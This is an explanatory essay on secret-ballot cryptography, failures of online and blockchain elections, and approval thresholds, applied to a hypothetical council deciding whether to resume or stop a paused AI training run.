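Receipt-freeness means that voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to. *TRIP* (2022) credits the idea to Benaloh and Tuinstra, and lists three attacks that receipt-freeness may not stop: a coercer can make people abstain, submit random or invalid ballots, or hand over their voting credentials. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson therefore defined coercion resistance, under which the coercer cannot tell whether a voter obeyed. This also protects against bribery, because voters can't prove to a buyer that they voted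 as agreed.

Their 2005 scheme relies on fake credentials. Each voter privately receives a secret credential at registration, and the authorities publish an encrypted list of the valid ones. A ballot contains an encrypted credential and an encrypted vote, but no name. A voter under pressure can invent a credential and give it to the bully, or vote with it while the bully watches. The board accepts that ballot like any other. Later, in private, the voter casts a ballot with the real credential. After voting closes, the trustees mix the ballots and compare each encrypted credential with the list. They discard the ballots whose credentials don't match, but because of the mixing, nobody can tell which of the original ballots were discarded.

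The scheme needs a private registration, an anonymous way to send ballots and a moment when nobody is watching the voter. It also protects voters better when there are many of them. Suppose a delegate gives a bully a fake credential, he votes with it, and she later votes with her real one. If the other six delegates have each voted once, the board now holds eight ballots and the trustees discard one, so the bully can infer that she tricked him. The council would have to add dummy ballots to hide this.

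*VoteAgain* (2020) lets voters replace a ballot they cast under pressure. A bully can defeat simple re-voting by staying with the voter until the polls close. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) uses vulnerabilities in a protocol called Loki to argue that voters need a secret arranged beforehand to resist this tactic.

Even a proof of coercion resistance depends on its definition and assumptions. *VoteAgain* found that an earlier model for re-voting was so flawed that proofs in it proved nothing about the real scheme. Küsters and Truderung (2009), in *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols*, identified the conditions under which Civitas, a system based on fake credentials, does and does not resist coercion.

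The *Survey on Remote Electronic Voting* (2017) found that every scheme it covered either needed a lot of resources from officials or asked voters to do things that were too complicated or unrealistic. It also describes a more modest aim, which Grewal and colleagues call coercion evidence. Their system lets anyone calculate from the public board the largest share of votes that could have been coerced, but it doesn't prevent coercion. If a coercer uses a stolen credential and the real voter also votes, the conflict counts as evidence. This could be enough for the council to reject a permission passed five to two, since one coerced vote could have decided it. But a losing delegate could fake the evidence, so Grewal and colleagues suggest either making that an offence or using a less exact test.

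### MACI and its coordinator

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI) in 2019 to make bribery harder in blockchain votes. According to the Ethereum Foundation, MACI is the most widely deployed system of its kind. Voters send encrypted messages to a smart contract, and only a coordinator can decrypt them. A message can contain a vote or replace the voter's key. A delegate can therefore take a bribe, secretly replace her key and show the briber a "yes" vote signed with the old one. That message is publicly visible on the blockchain, but the coordinator doesn't count it.

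At the end, the coordinator publishes the total with a zero-knowledge proof that it was correctly counted from all the messages under the rules, so the coordinator cannot invent or omit votes. But the coordinator sees every vote and every change of key, and could tell the briber which votes were worthless. The coordinator could also refuse to publish a result. None of the seven members could safely do this job for the others.

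### Could a program replace the people who hold the keys?

In *Obfuscation: building the final boss of cryptography (Part I)* (29 June 2026), Buterin described a way to remove both coordinators and trustees. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but hides how it works, which Buterin called "hiding the code, not the data", according to Unchained. An obfuscated voting program could contain the decryption key, read the encrypted ballots and output only the total. Nobody could extract the key, so nobody would have to be trusted with it.

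The program would still need a blockchain, because obfuscation can't stop people from copying it. Someone with a copy could run it on six ballots, then on all seven, and find the last vote by subtraction. The program would have to reject any set of ballots except the one the blockchain showed as final.

Nobody can build this yet. Researchers proved in 2001 that an ideal form of obfuscation is impossible, and have since pursued a weaker one called indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees only that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that do the same thing. Buterin wrote that this is achievable under reasonable assumptions, but that with cautious settings the programs would run for longer than the lifetime of the universe. The long running time comes from layering several advanced kinds of encryption, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik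 Buterin Calls Obfuscation Cryptography’s Ultimate Challenge*.

Experiments with less cautious designs are also far from usable. Machina iO, a research team at the Ethereum Foundation, can take more than six hours to obfuscate a 4-bit circuit, and the result fills 50 gigabytes, according to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*. Buterin suggested improving the existing constructions, accepting bolder mathematical assumptions or finding new methods. He thought the first approach might eventually cut a run to "only a day" on a powerful graphics card, according to the Turkish report *Vitalik Buterin gizli oylama için yeni bir kriptografi yolu önerdi*.

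A nearer alternative is Interfold, which computes on encrypted votes and proves the result. It still depends on a committee. As The Defiant reported, it can only add votes because multiplication takes too much computation, but addition is enough for the council's count.

Interfold's voting system uses an encryption method called BFV, whose security became a little less certain in late 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some problems in structured lattices, the mathematics behind BFV and much post-quantum cryptography. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers*, the algorithm beats known methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. Buterin called the findings "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious" and asked for backup methods.

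Old ballots are a bigger problem, because replacing the algorithm later does not protect copies already made. A large quantum computer would break ElGamal, and anyone can copy the encrypted ballots from a public bulletin board and keep them until such a computer exists. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported the US National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". Some schemes avoid this by posting commitments that hide the vote even from unlimited computing power, and privately sending the trustees the data needed to open them. An employee who might face reprisals in twenty years would need such a scheme.

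### Who should vote in secret?

The seven delegates probably should not vote in secret, because they have to answer to the people they represent. In a secret vote, a developer could call for caution in public but vote to resume, and a government could not tell whether its delegate had followed instructions. Open votes also help a powerful state or an investor check whether a threat worked, but signed votes with published reasons are still better for the council, since the main purpose of a joint decision is to make its members answerable to one another.

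By contrast, an employee who thinks the new containment system is unsafe may lose her job for saying so, and an outside expert may depend on a developer for funding or access to models. Their opinions are useful only if they can give them honestly. The council could hold a secret ballot among such people on whether the fixes work, publish the count and then vote openly, with any member who disregards the result explaining why.

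### What the result reveals in a small group

Even if the council voted in secret, a seven-to-nil result would show how everyone voted. No encryption can prevent this, because the published total reveals it. The definition of coercion resistance in *VoteAgain*, for example, excludes whatever a coercer can learn from the result.

A result that isn't unanimous can also reveal individual votes. After a six-to-one vote in favor, the dissenter knows that everyone else voted yes. After a five-to-two vote, the two dissenters know the same if they tell each other how they voted. In general, any group can subtract its own votes from the total, and if the remaining votes are all "yes" or all "no", the group knows how everyone else voted.

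Small groups that usually agree are especially likely to reveal everyone's vote through a unanimous result. If each of seven delegates independently has a 90% chance of voting yes, all seven will vote yes about 48% of the time. With a hundred voters, that would happen about once in 38,000 votes. The council could publish only whether the motion passed, so that seven to nil would look the same as five to two. The trustees could decrypt the total in private and prove that it was at least five, but they would still learn the total. Two dissenters who knew each other's votes could also work out that the other five had voted yes.

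### Petitions without a list of signers

Employees who want a run to stay paused could start a petition without waiting for the council to ask them, but an ordinary petition produces a list of names. In Venezuela, 2.4 million people signed for a recall vote against President Hugo Chávez in 2004. A legislator published the signers' names and identity numbers, and public-sector workers on the list lost their jobs. The Ethereum Foundation cites this case to explain why it designed a petition that publishes a count and never creates such a list.

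A signer needs a credential showing that she belongs to an eligible group. Her device then creates a zero-knowledge proof that she holds one, along with a one-time tag derived from her secret and the petition. If she signs again, her device produces the same tag and the smart contract rejects it, but the tag doesn't reveal who she is. A relayer bundles her signature with others and passes them on to the blockchain. After a two-week period for disputes, anyone can compute how many people in each group signed and whether each group reached its minimum. A petition across the council's two developers could, for instance, require 200 signatures from each.

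The device also overwrites the secret data for each petition once the dispute period ends, so somebody who seizes the device a year later can't use that data to find out what its owner signed.

The design is a proof of concept with serious limits. It handles at most 200 signatures per petition, relies on signers to describe themselves truthfully and lets the relayer see the network address each signature comes from. Unlike MACI, it can't stop bribery, and anyone can follow the count while people are still signing. Small groups are a problem here too. If the petition counted a five-person containment team separately and all five signed, their employer would know every name, so the organiser should merge such a team with a larger department.

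The petition also relies on whoever issues the credentials. A developer that issued them to its own staff could leave out likely critics, or invent employees to sign a counter-petition. An outside body such as a trade union or professional association would be safer, provided it could check who worked at the company without telling the company who had asked for a credential.

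## What has gone wrong in elections run online or on a blockchain?

A voting scheme that is sound in theory can still fail on real phones and servers. Insecure apps, weak encryption keys and lost keys have all caused trouble in online elections. In *Going from bad to worse*, Park, Specter and colleagues (2021) argue that online voting will remain unsuitable for political elections for the foreseeable future, and that a blockchain only adds to the problems.

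### The argument against online voting

Park and colleagues worry most about what they call serious failures, in which an error or an attack changes the result and either nobody can detect the change or nobody can repair it without a new election. Paper ballots can fail in this way too, for instance if an official handles them in secret, but an attacker has to reach them physically and change them one by one. Changing one line of code could alter millions of electronic ballots at once.

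Such an attack may also be cheap. An undisclosed flaw in Android phones cost about $60,000 to buy in 2012. Even if turning one into a working attack cost a hundred times as much, as Park and colleagues assume, that $6 million would be less than 1% of what one candidate's campaign spent in the 2016 US presidential election.

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Voters use phones and computers that an attacker may control. The attacker can then show a voter one choice and send another.
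2. Cryptography protects a ballot after it leaves the device, so it can't correct a vote that the device has already changed.
3. A blockchain can at most serve as the bulletin board, which an ordinary database could do more simply.
4. A blockchain adds new ways to fail. Attackers can flood it until the deadline passes, the computers that run it can collude, and repairs take longer because nobody can impose them. In 2020, 27% of the Bitcoin network still had a flaw that its finders had disclosed in 2018.

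Cryptography can help with insecure phones more than this argument suggests. As described earlier, a delegate can open some of her encrypted ballots on another device to catch a phone that encrypts the wrong vote. Park and colleagues call end-to-end verifiable systems promising but consider them unsuitable for political elections without paper. One reason is that a voter who discovers an error also has to convince others of it, and officials may be unable to tell her complaint from a false one meant to discredit the election.

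The objection to blockchains depends partly on who runs the vote. Park and colleagues point out that a government already runs a political election and so has little use for a record that many parties maintain. The objection is weaker for the seven-member council, which has no central authority. Park and colleagues also warn that the few computers behind a closed blockchain may be very similar, which is another reason for the council's members to run different software.

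### Voatz and the voter's phone

In the 2018 midterm elections, West Virginia let some people, mainly military personnel overseas, vote through a phone app called Voatz. The app's maker said a blockchain, biometric checks and a mix-net protected the votes. By early 2020, the company claimed that the app had been used to cast more than 80,000 votes in over 50 elections, according to Trail of Bits' *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020).

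Voatz had published no formal description of its voting system, so Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, in *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*, reverse-engineered its Android app and wrote a replacement for its server. This let them run mock elections without interfering with a real one. They found that an attacker with full control of a phone could disable the app's malware scanner and change the vote while the screen looked normal. An eavesdropper on the network could potentially learn how someone had voted.

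The blockchain gave little protection against any of this. The app sent each vote to the company's server, which could read and change it before it reached the blockchain. The app never checked what the blockchain had recorded, and its feature for verifying a vote was unfinished. Specter and colleagues could not examine the real server, but their attacks worked even though they assumed, in the company's favour, that the blockchain stored every message and that nobody could alter it.

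The company also discouraged outside scrutiny. When a University of Michigan researcher examined the app in 2018, the company reported him to the authorities, and the FBI opened an investigation. Trail of Bits, a security firm that later audited the system, noted that four earlier assessments had not settled doubts about it.

### Moscow's short keys

Moscow was more open. It let voters in three of 45 districts vote online in its September 2019 city parliament election. It published code in July and offered up to two million roubles, then about $30,000, to anyone who could break the system. One challenge was to decrypt test ballots within 12 hours, the length of the voting day.

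*Breaking the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System* (Gaudry and Golovnev, 2019) showed that the system's encryption keys were far too short. The system encrypted each ballot in three layers, each with its own key. An ordinary desktop computer could find each secret key in less than nine minutes. The extra layers added little security because an attacker could work on all three keys at the same time.

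The blockchain may have caused this mistake. The designers had planned to decrypt the ballots in a smart contract, and the keys were just short enough for the contract's programming language to handle directly as whole numbers. Gaudry and Golovnev suspect a connection but cannot prove it.

The city then lengthened the keys, but the new version still leaked part of each vote. The same leak occurs in the toy system from the last section, which uses remainders after division by 23. Half of the 22 non-zero remainders are "squares", meaning that some square number leaves them. Multiplying a square by another non-zero remainder gives a square only if that remainder is also a square. The public key, 13, is a square because 6² = 36 leaves 13, so every power of 13 is a square too. Suppose a ballot's second number is a power of 13 multiplied by the candidate's number. It is then always a square for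 candidate 3, because 3 is a square (7² = 49 leaves 3), and never for candidate 5, because 5 is not. Anyone can check this without the secret key. In a district with two leading candidates, where only one has a square number, the check would reveal most votes.

Gaudry and Golovnev found that the designers first denied that this second flaw was dangerous, then fixed it, updating the public code two days before the election. Park and colleagues, however, write that the city appears to have largely ignored the flaw. More than 10,000 people used the system, and in one district fewer than 100 votes separated the top two candidates.

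After the polls closed, the organisers published the secret key on the blockchain so that voters could check the decryption. This also let anyone decrypt every ballot. A few hours later the organisers cut off access to the blockchain, but journalists at Meduza, an online newspaper, had already saved the data and later published 9,810 decrypted ballots. Although the blockchain was append-only, the organisers could still stop the public from reading it. Nobody could cut off the council's members in this way, because each keeps a full copy of the record.

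Gaudry and Golovnev mainly blame the lack of a public specification and the rushed changes before the election. A council under pressure to restart an expensive training run might be tempted to make similar last-minute changes. It should postpone the vote instead, since the run is already paused.

### A flawed proof in Switzerland

Swiss Post also opened its voting system to public testing in 2019. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found a flaw in the proof meant to show that the mixing servers had not altered any ballots. The proof used commitments that could have a trapdoor, a secret number that lets anyone who knows it open a commitment to a different value. A mixing server's operator who knew this number could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed every check.

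This kind of flaw is especially dangerous because it also undermines the audit, so a thousand observers could repeat the check and all get the same wrong answer. Switzerland scrapped that attempt at online voting in 2019 after researchers found flaws in the source code, according to the news digest Briefly. Publishing the code exposed the flaws, as intended, but only because people with rare expertise read it.

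### The cryptographers who lost a key

In autumn 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body of the people who design such systems, used Helios to hold an election for three directors and four officers (IACR, 2025). Members voted from 17 October to 16 November, according to Briefly's *Cryptology association lost key needed to run its election*. The three members of the election committee served as trustees, and all three had to supply their shares of the key to decrypt the result.

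Two trustees supplied their key shares, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his. Nobody had attacked the election, and the encryption had worked as designed. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's statement, which called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The association explained that requiring all three shares had prevented any two trustees from colluding to decrypt votes, but that it was now technically impossible to obtain the result.

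The association declared the election void and opened a new one on 21 November, due to close on 20 December, as CyberMaterial reported. It also decided that two of the three key shares would be enough to decrypt the result in future. Yung resigned as trustee and was replaced by Michel Abdalla, according to NDTV. Abdalla was the association's president, and his post was one of those up for election. The council could avoid this overlap by using the outside trustees suggested earlier.

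For the cryptographers, collusion had evidently seemed a much greater risk than locking themselves out, Heise's *WTF* observed. A simple calculation shows what that choice cost. Suppose each trustee independently has a 5% chance of losing the key. All three keep their keys with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%, so a 3-of-3 rule fails 14.3% of the time, about one election in seven. A 2-of-3 rule fails only if at least two trustees lose their keys:

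3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

The price is that any two trustees can now secretly decrypt a ballot. Suppose, again for illustration, that each trustee also has an independent 5% chance of being willing to do so:

| Shares needed | Chance of losing the result | Chance that enough trustees would break secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
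| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.4% | 0.0006% |

With three trustees, the association could reduce one risk only by increasing the other. With five or seven, a council could make both small. Backups would also help. If each of three trustees kept two copies of their key in separate places, and each copy had a 5% chance of loss, a 3-of-3 rule would fail only about 0.7% of the time, and decrypting a ballot would still require all three trustees. But there would be twice as many copies for a thief to steal.

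Shortly before voting opens, trustees should also prove that they still have their shares, so that the council can create a new key if needed. An abstract that IACR (2024) had circulated the year before warned that using trustees "is more challenging than it might seem". It reported that one of the few published methods for creating such a shared key in elections was insecure.

### When every copy fails together

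The calculation above assumes that trustees lose their keys independently. A failure in Basel in March 2026 shows why that may be too optimistic. The canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes cast in a national referendum, most of them by Swiss citizens abroad. The keys were on USB sticks, all of which failed, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026) notes that the canton had three such sticks. If each stick had an independent 5% chance of failing, all three would fail about once in 8,000 elections. A common cause, such as a bad batch, a mistake in preparing the sticks or sabotage, is much more likely.

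Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* reported that the canton at first said there was no sign of outside manipulation. According to Swissinfo, prosecutors later reported evidence that raised an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, and Basel suspended its e-voting trial until the end of 2026. This suspicion doesn't establish fraud. But a council that could not decrypt a close vote would also face the question of whether there was fraud, and each side might accuse the other of destroying the keys. Its trustees should store their key shares on different types of hardware from different suppliers, and prepare them separately.

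### What Switzerland and Estonia can say in reply

The canton insisted that the USB sticks had no connection to Swiss Post's voting system, but the ballots went uncounted whichever component failed. Switzerland does limit the damage from such failures by licensing online voting for only part of the electorate, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery. Basel's lost votes were less than 4% of the canton's total and could not have changed any result, according to Briefly. The council can't limit the damage this way because each delegate has a seventh of the vote.

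Estonia has used online voting in binding elections since 2005. Voters can check on a second device that the server received the right vote, and can vote again if someone pressured them. Two decades of use show that a country can run such a system routinely, but they are weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with a vote. Verified Voting, an American group that campaigns for secure elections, points out that a successful attack on an online election may never be discovered.

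Attackers can also exploit systems that let voters change their votes. Specter and colleagues describe an attack, which other researchers demonstrated on the Estonian system, in which malware lets a person vote normally and then replaces her vote after she closes the program. A council that lets delegates change their votes should therefore notify them of every change through a separate channel.

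### What would carry over to the council

An attack on the council would need to reach far fewer devices than an attack on a national election. If four members want to resume the run and three don't, malware on one opponent's device can cast the fifth vote. Park and colleagues' estimate of $6 million would be small compared with what the paused model might earn. Devices used only for voting would be harder to infect than ordinary phones, but keeping them offline wouldn't guarantee their security, since attackers have infected offline computers through USB sticks.

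Because the council votes openly, each delegate can look up her recorded vote on another member's computer and object if it is wrong, which she could not do in a secret election. She should also sign a paper copy so that the others don't have to take her word for how she voted. These checks make the vote software independent, meaning that an undetected software error cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. Park and colleagues want every election to have this property. Paper is a burden when millions vote, but seven signed sheets are little work. The developer should not restart the run until the members have compared the sheets with the record.

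Key loss and flawed code are just as likely in a small group. Losing a decryption key would matter only for secret ballots, while a stolen signing key could let someone forge a member's approval. The council can recover from a lost result more easily than a country can. MIT CSAIL quotes Ronald Rivest, one of Park's co-authors, as saying that after a compromised election there is no way to "make voters whole again". Seven delegates can vote again the next day if nobody has acted on a false result.

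Other dangers are smaller when there are fewer voters. Voatz relied on an outside company to compare photographs of voters' faces with their identity documents, whereas the council's members already know its seven delegates. Large-scale vote buying is also impossible with only seven votes. Someone could still pressure a single delegate, and each vote is worth more to a briber, but the other members know whom to protect and whose sudden change of mind to question.

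The separate secret ballot among employees and outside experts would be much closer to an ordinary online election. Many voters would use their own phones, some would fear their employers, and none could use a public record of their vote to show that it had been recorded wrongly. This is another reason to keep the ballot advisory, and no program should automatically permit the run to resume based on its result.

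## How many approvals should it take to permit or stop a risky step?

The council can make a mistake by permitting an unsafe step or by blocking a safe one. Requiring more approvals makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses this trade-off for committees that accept or reject projects. The council's five-of-seven rule has so far been based partly on what two faulty computers could do. Whether five is also the right number when every computer works depends on how well the members judge and how much worse one mistake is than the other.

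### What each threshold lets through

Suppose each member independently approves an unsafe step with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.8. These figures are only for illustration. The chance that at least five approve an unsafe step is

21 × 0.2<sup>5</sup> × 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 7 × 0.2<sup>6</sup> × 0.8 + 0.2<sup>7</sup> = 0.0047,

where 21 is the number of ways to choose five members out of seven, and 7 the number of ways to choose six. The same method gives the other thresholds:

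| Approvals needed | Unsafe steps permitted | Safe steps permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 42% | 99.96% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 57.7% |
| 7 | 0.001% | 21% |

If the council requires five approvals instead of four, it permits unsafe steps one-seventh as often, but it blocks about 15% of safe steps instead of 3%. If it requires unanimity, it blocks 79% of safe steps.

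Sah and Stiglitz give a formula for the best threshold. With the council's numbers, each approval multiplies the odds that the step is safe by four, and each refusal divides them by four. A vote with *j* approvals therefore multiplies the odds by 4<sup>2*j*−7</sup>. The council should permit the step if this number exceeds *w*, which is the odds that a step is unsafe before anyone votes, multiplied by how many times worse it is to permit an unsafe step than to block a safe one. Four approvals are best if *w* lies between ¼ and 4, five if it lies between 4 and 64, and six if it lies between 64 and 1,024. Unanimity makes sense only if *w* is above 1,024.

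If half of all requests are unsafe, *w* is the ratio of the two harms, so five-of-seven suits a council that thinks a wrong permission is 4 to 64 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If only one request in ten is unsafe, the range becomes 36 to 576 times. The members will disagree about this ratio because it depends on their values. They should settle it before they see any test results, while nobody knows which threshold would favour their side.

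The wrong threshold can also give members a reason to vote against their own judgement. Under unanimity, a doubtful member's vote matters only if the other six approve. Six approvals against her one doubt multiply the odds of safety by 1,024, so she should approve despite her doubt unless *w* is higher than that. If everyone reasons like this, all seven may approve a step that each thinks unsafe. With five-of-seven approval, her vote matters only if four others approve and two refuse. With her doubt, the count is four to three, which multiplies the odds by only 4, so she should vote as she believes whenever *w* is between 4 and 64. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes this reasoning for court juries but gives reasons to doubt that many people follow it, since they may not calculate so far or may want to vote sincerely.

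### Condorcet's theorem and shared errors

The case for letting several members judge goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right then rises with each pair of voters added and approaches 100%. Seven members who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 96.7% of the time, but this falls to 71% if each is right only 60% of the time. If members are wrong more often than right, a majority vote is less reliable than a single member's judgment. With seven members who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time.

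A narrow vote is much weaker evidence than these averages suggest. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right as 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)<sup>*d*</sup>), where *p* is each voter's chance of being right, *q* the chance of being wrong and *d* the margin in votes. A four-to-three vote on the council is right 80% of the time, no more often than a single member. A five-to-two vote is right 98.5% of the time.

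Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot prevents members from copying one another, but they may still have read the same misleading report. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors can help the jury interpret the hair correctly but cannot reveal how it got there. In their model, as the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches but cannot exceed the chance that the evidence is not misleading, so even a unanimous verdict from a huge jury may leave reasonable doubt.

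Suppose that in 10% of cases all seven council members rely on one safety evaluation, which is wrong with probability 0.2. The five-of-seven rule then permits unsafe steps with probability

0.9 × 0.0047 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.024,

or 2.4% of the time, about five times as often as before. A stricter threshold hardly helps. Unanimity would lower the figure only to 2.0%, while the share of safe steps permitted would fall from 85% to 27%. If the members instead relied on two independent evaluations and approved only when both found the step safe, the five-of-seven rule would permit 0.8% of unsafe steps and still 83% of safe ones. Paying a second laboratory is therefore a much better use of the council's effort than asking for two more signatures.

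In this example, a unanimous approval is weaker evidence of safety than a split one. If safe and unsafe requests are equally common, a step that all seven members approve is safe 93% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a step approved five to two. The two refusals show that the members did not all follow the same evaluation. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) finds that unanimity can mislead in this way when errors are more closely linked in bad cases than in good ones.

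Their model also gives a limit for very large committees. Each voter's judgement combines a shared part and a private part, and a correlation *ρ* measures how much is shared. As the committee grows, the majority's error approaches

Φ(−Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are right 80% of the time and a correlation of 0.5, this is 11.7%, so even a million of them would be wrong more than one time in nine.

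The choice of threshold still matters when voters share errors. Li and Hai tested their method on approve-or-reject votes by language models. About four fifths of the improvement over simple majority came from adjusting the threshold to the harm done by wrong approvals and wrong rejections, and the rest came from allowing for shared error.

Discussion among the members spreads evidence that only one of them had, which usually improves everyone's judgement, but it also exposes them all to the same bad argument. The council could use the commitments described earlier to lock in each member's first opinion before the meeting. The record would then show how many members had reached the conclusion on their own.

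### When one optimist is enough

Without a council, every developer that can take a risky step decides for itself, as in the first row of the table. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this leads to too many harmful steps even if everyone wants the best for the world. Each actor estimates the value of the step with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic actor therefore decides for everyone, and the more actors there are, the further the highest estimate tends to be above the true value. If the step's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, the chance that at least one actor takes it is about even with four actors and 70% with seven.

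One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, and only one person had to expect little harm for the release to happen. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block a step. In the last row of the table, unanimity blocks 79% of safe steps, the same rate at which a single-approval rule permits unsafe ones. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example.

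They offer several remedies. The actors can share their data and reasoning, although this takes time and spreading the data may be dangerous. An actor who cannot consult the others can ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably, and require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of their model, the estimate must exceed zero by 0.54 standard deviations for two actors and by one for four. Actors can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group, for instance through a majority vote, which comes close to the best possible result in their simulations.

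Such restraint has worked at least once. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. But they had no rival who expected to win a race by ignoring the moratorium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence and finds that actors who fear a catastrophe have more reason to move first if they trust their own safeguards more than a rival's. A majority vote helps only if such an actor accepts the result. Bostrom and colleagues discuss whether to exclude a participant who intends to go ahead whatever the others decide.

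Critics object that many valuable acts were unilateral. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have refused. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history overall, but they reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that earlier societies may have been too obedient for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them. The objection is strong for whistleblowers but much weaker for training runs, because a council can require five approvals to restart a run and still let anyone criticise it without approval.

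### Stopping a system that is already running

The same threshold has very different effects depending on what happens if the council fails to reach it. Suppose that a member votes to stop an unsafe system with probability 0.8, just as she would refuse to permit it in the first place:

| Votes needed to change anything | Unsafe system runs, if the default is "stopped" | Unsafe system runs, if the default is "running" |
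|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 14.8% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.001% | 79% |

A seven-member council that needs five votes both to permit and to stop is about thirty times as likely to leave an unsafe system running as to start one. Raising the threshold makes the council less likely to start an unsafe system but also less likely to stop one that is already running. To apply the same standard in both cases, the council should let a system run only while at least five members support it, so any three can stop it.

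Absent members make the default even more important. If two members don't answer, the other five must all agree, and the chance of stopping an unsafe system that is already running falls from 85% to 33%.

Antarctica offers some evidence of how a default can favour existing arrangements. The states that jointly govern it decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state blocks it. Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, compared 366 working papers submitted to the Antarctic Treaty meetings since 1991. The states adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements at the meeting where they were submitted, but only 38% of proposals for new ones. They more often postponed proposals for new arrangements, or agreed to them without a formal instrument, than recorded a disagreement. In 2025 they updated the management plan for one emperor penguin colony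 while still disagreeing about special protection for the species.

New proposals may have been more controversial, so the default may not explain the whole difference, but a council whose default is "running" should still expect new safety conditions to be delayed in the same way. Negotiations may also weaken those conditions. In van Elteren and Kleshnina's model, the member least willing to accept a proposal limits how demanding it can be, however many others want more. Under a five-of-seven rule, the two most reluctant members can be outvoted, so the third most reluctant sets the limit.

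The council should therefore make "stopped" the default for training runs and let permissions expire, so that supporters need five votes again to continue. This default is less suitable for a model that hospitals or power grids already depend on, because a sudden stop could also do harm. For such a model, the council should agree in advance on a reduced service that continues during a stop.

### False alarms and deliberate blocking

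If three members can stop a system, they will wrongly stop a safe one in 14.8% of votes. If they vote every month and their errors are independent from one vote to the next, a safe system has an 85% chance of being wrongly stopped at least once in a year. If the system is unsafe in only one vote out of a hundred, about fifteen out of sixteen stops will be mistakes.

This is tolerable if each stop is short. Three members could stop a system for two weeks while a laboratory repeats the disputed test, and then the council would vote on whether to resume. If the new test makes the second judgement independent of the first, a safe system has a 2.2% chance of failing both votes. An unsafe one would still almost never return to service.

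Members may also vote strategically. A rival developer might refuse every request to slow a competitor. One such member reduces the share of safe steps permitted from 85% to 66%, two reduce it to 33%, and three block everything. To make this harder, the council could require each member who votes no to name a test result or repair that would change their vote. This wouldn't stop a determined blocker, but the others could see when one kept inventing new demands.

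If the council's two developers automatically approve everything, unsafe steps pass 5.8% of the time instead of 0.5%, because only three of the other five members need to approve. A developer should therefore not vote on its own training run. A developer could also keep resubmitting a rejected request. If the members judged an unsafe run afresh each time, ten attempts would raise its chance of approval from 0.5% to 4.6%, so the council should reconsider a request only when there is new evidence.

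Van Elteren and Kleshnina point out that a member who opposes a proposal may let it pass because blocking it would make others less willing to cooperate with it later. A state that relies on a developer's models might stay silent for this reason. Under a consensus rule, its silence lets the proposal through, so the council should count only signed approvals.

### Release, restrict or delay

So far the council has had two options. With three or more, majority preferences can go round in a circle, as Condorcet also discovered and *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) recounts. Suppose the paused run has finished and the members must decide what to do with the model:

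| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Release | Restrict | Delay |
| 2 | Restrict | Delay | Release |
| 2 | Delay | Release | Restrict |

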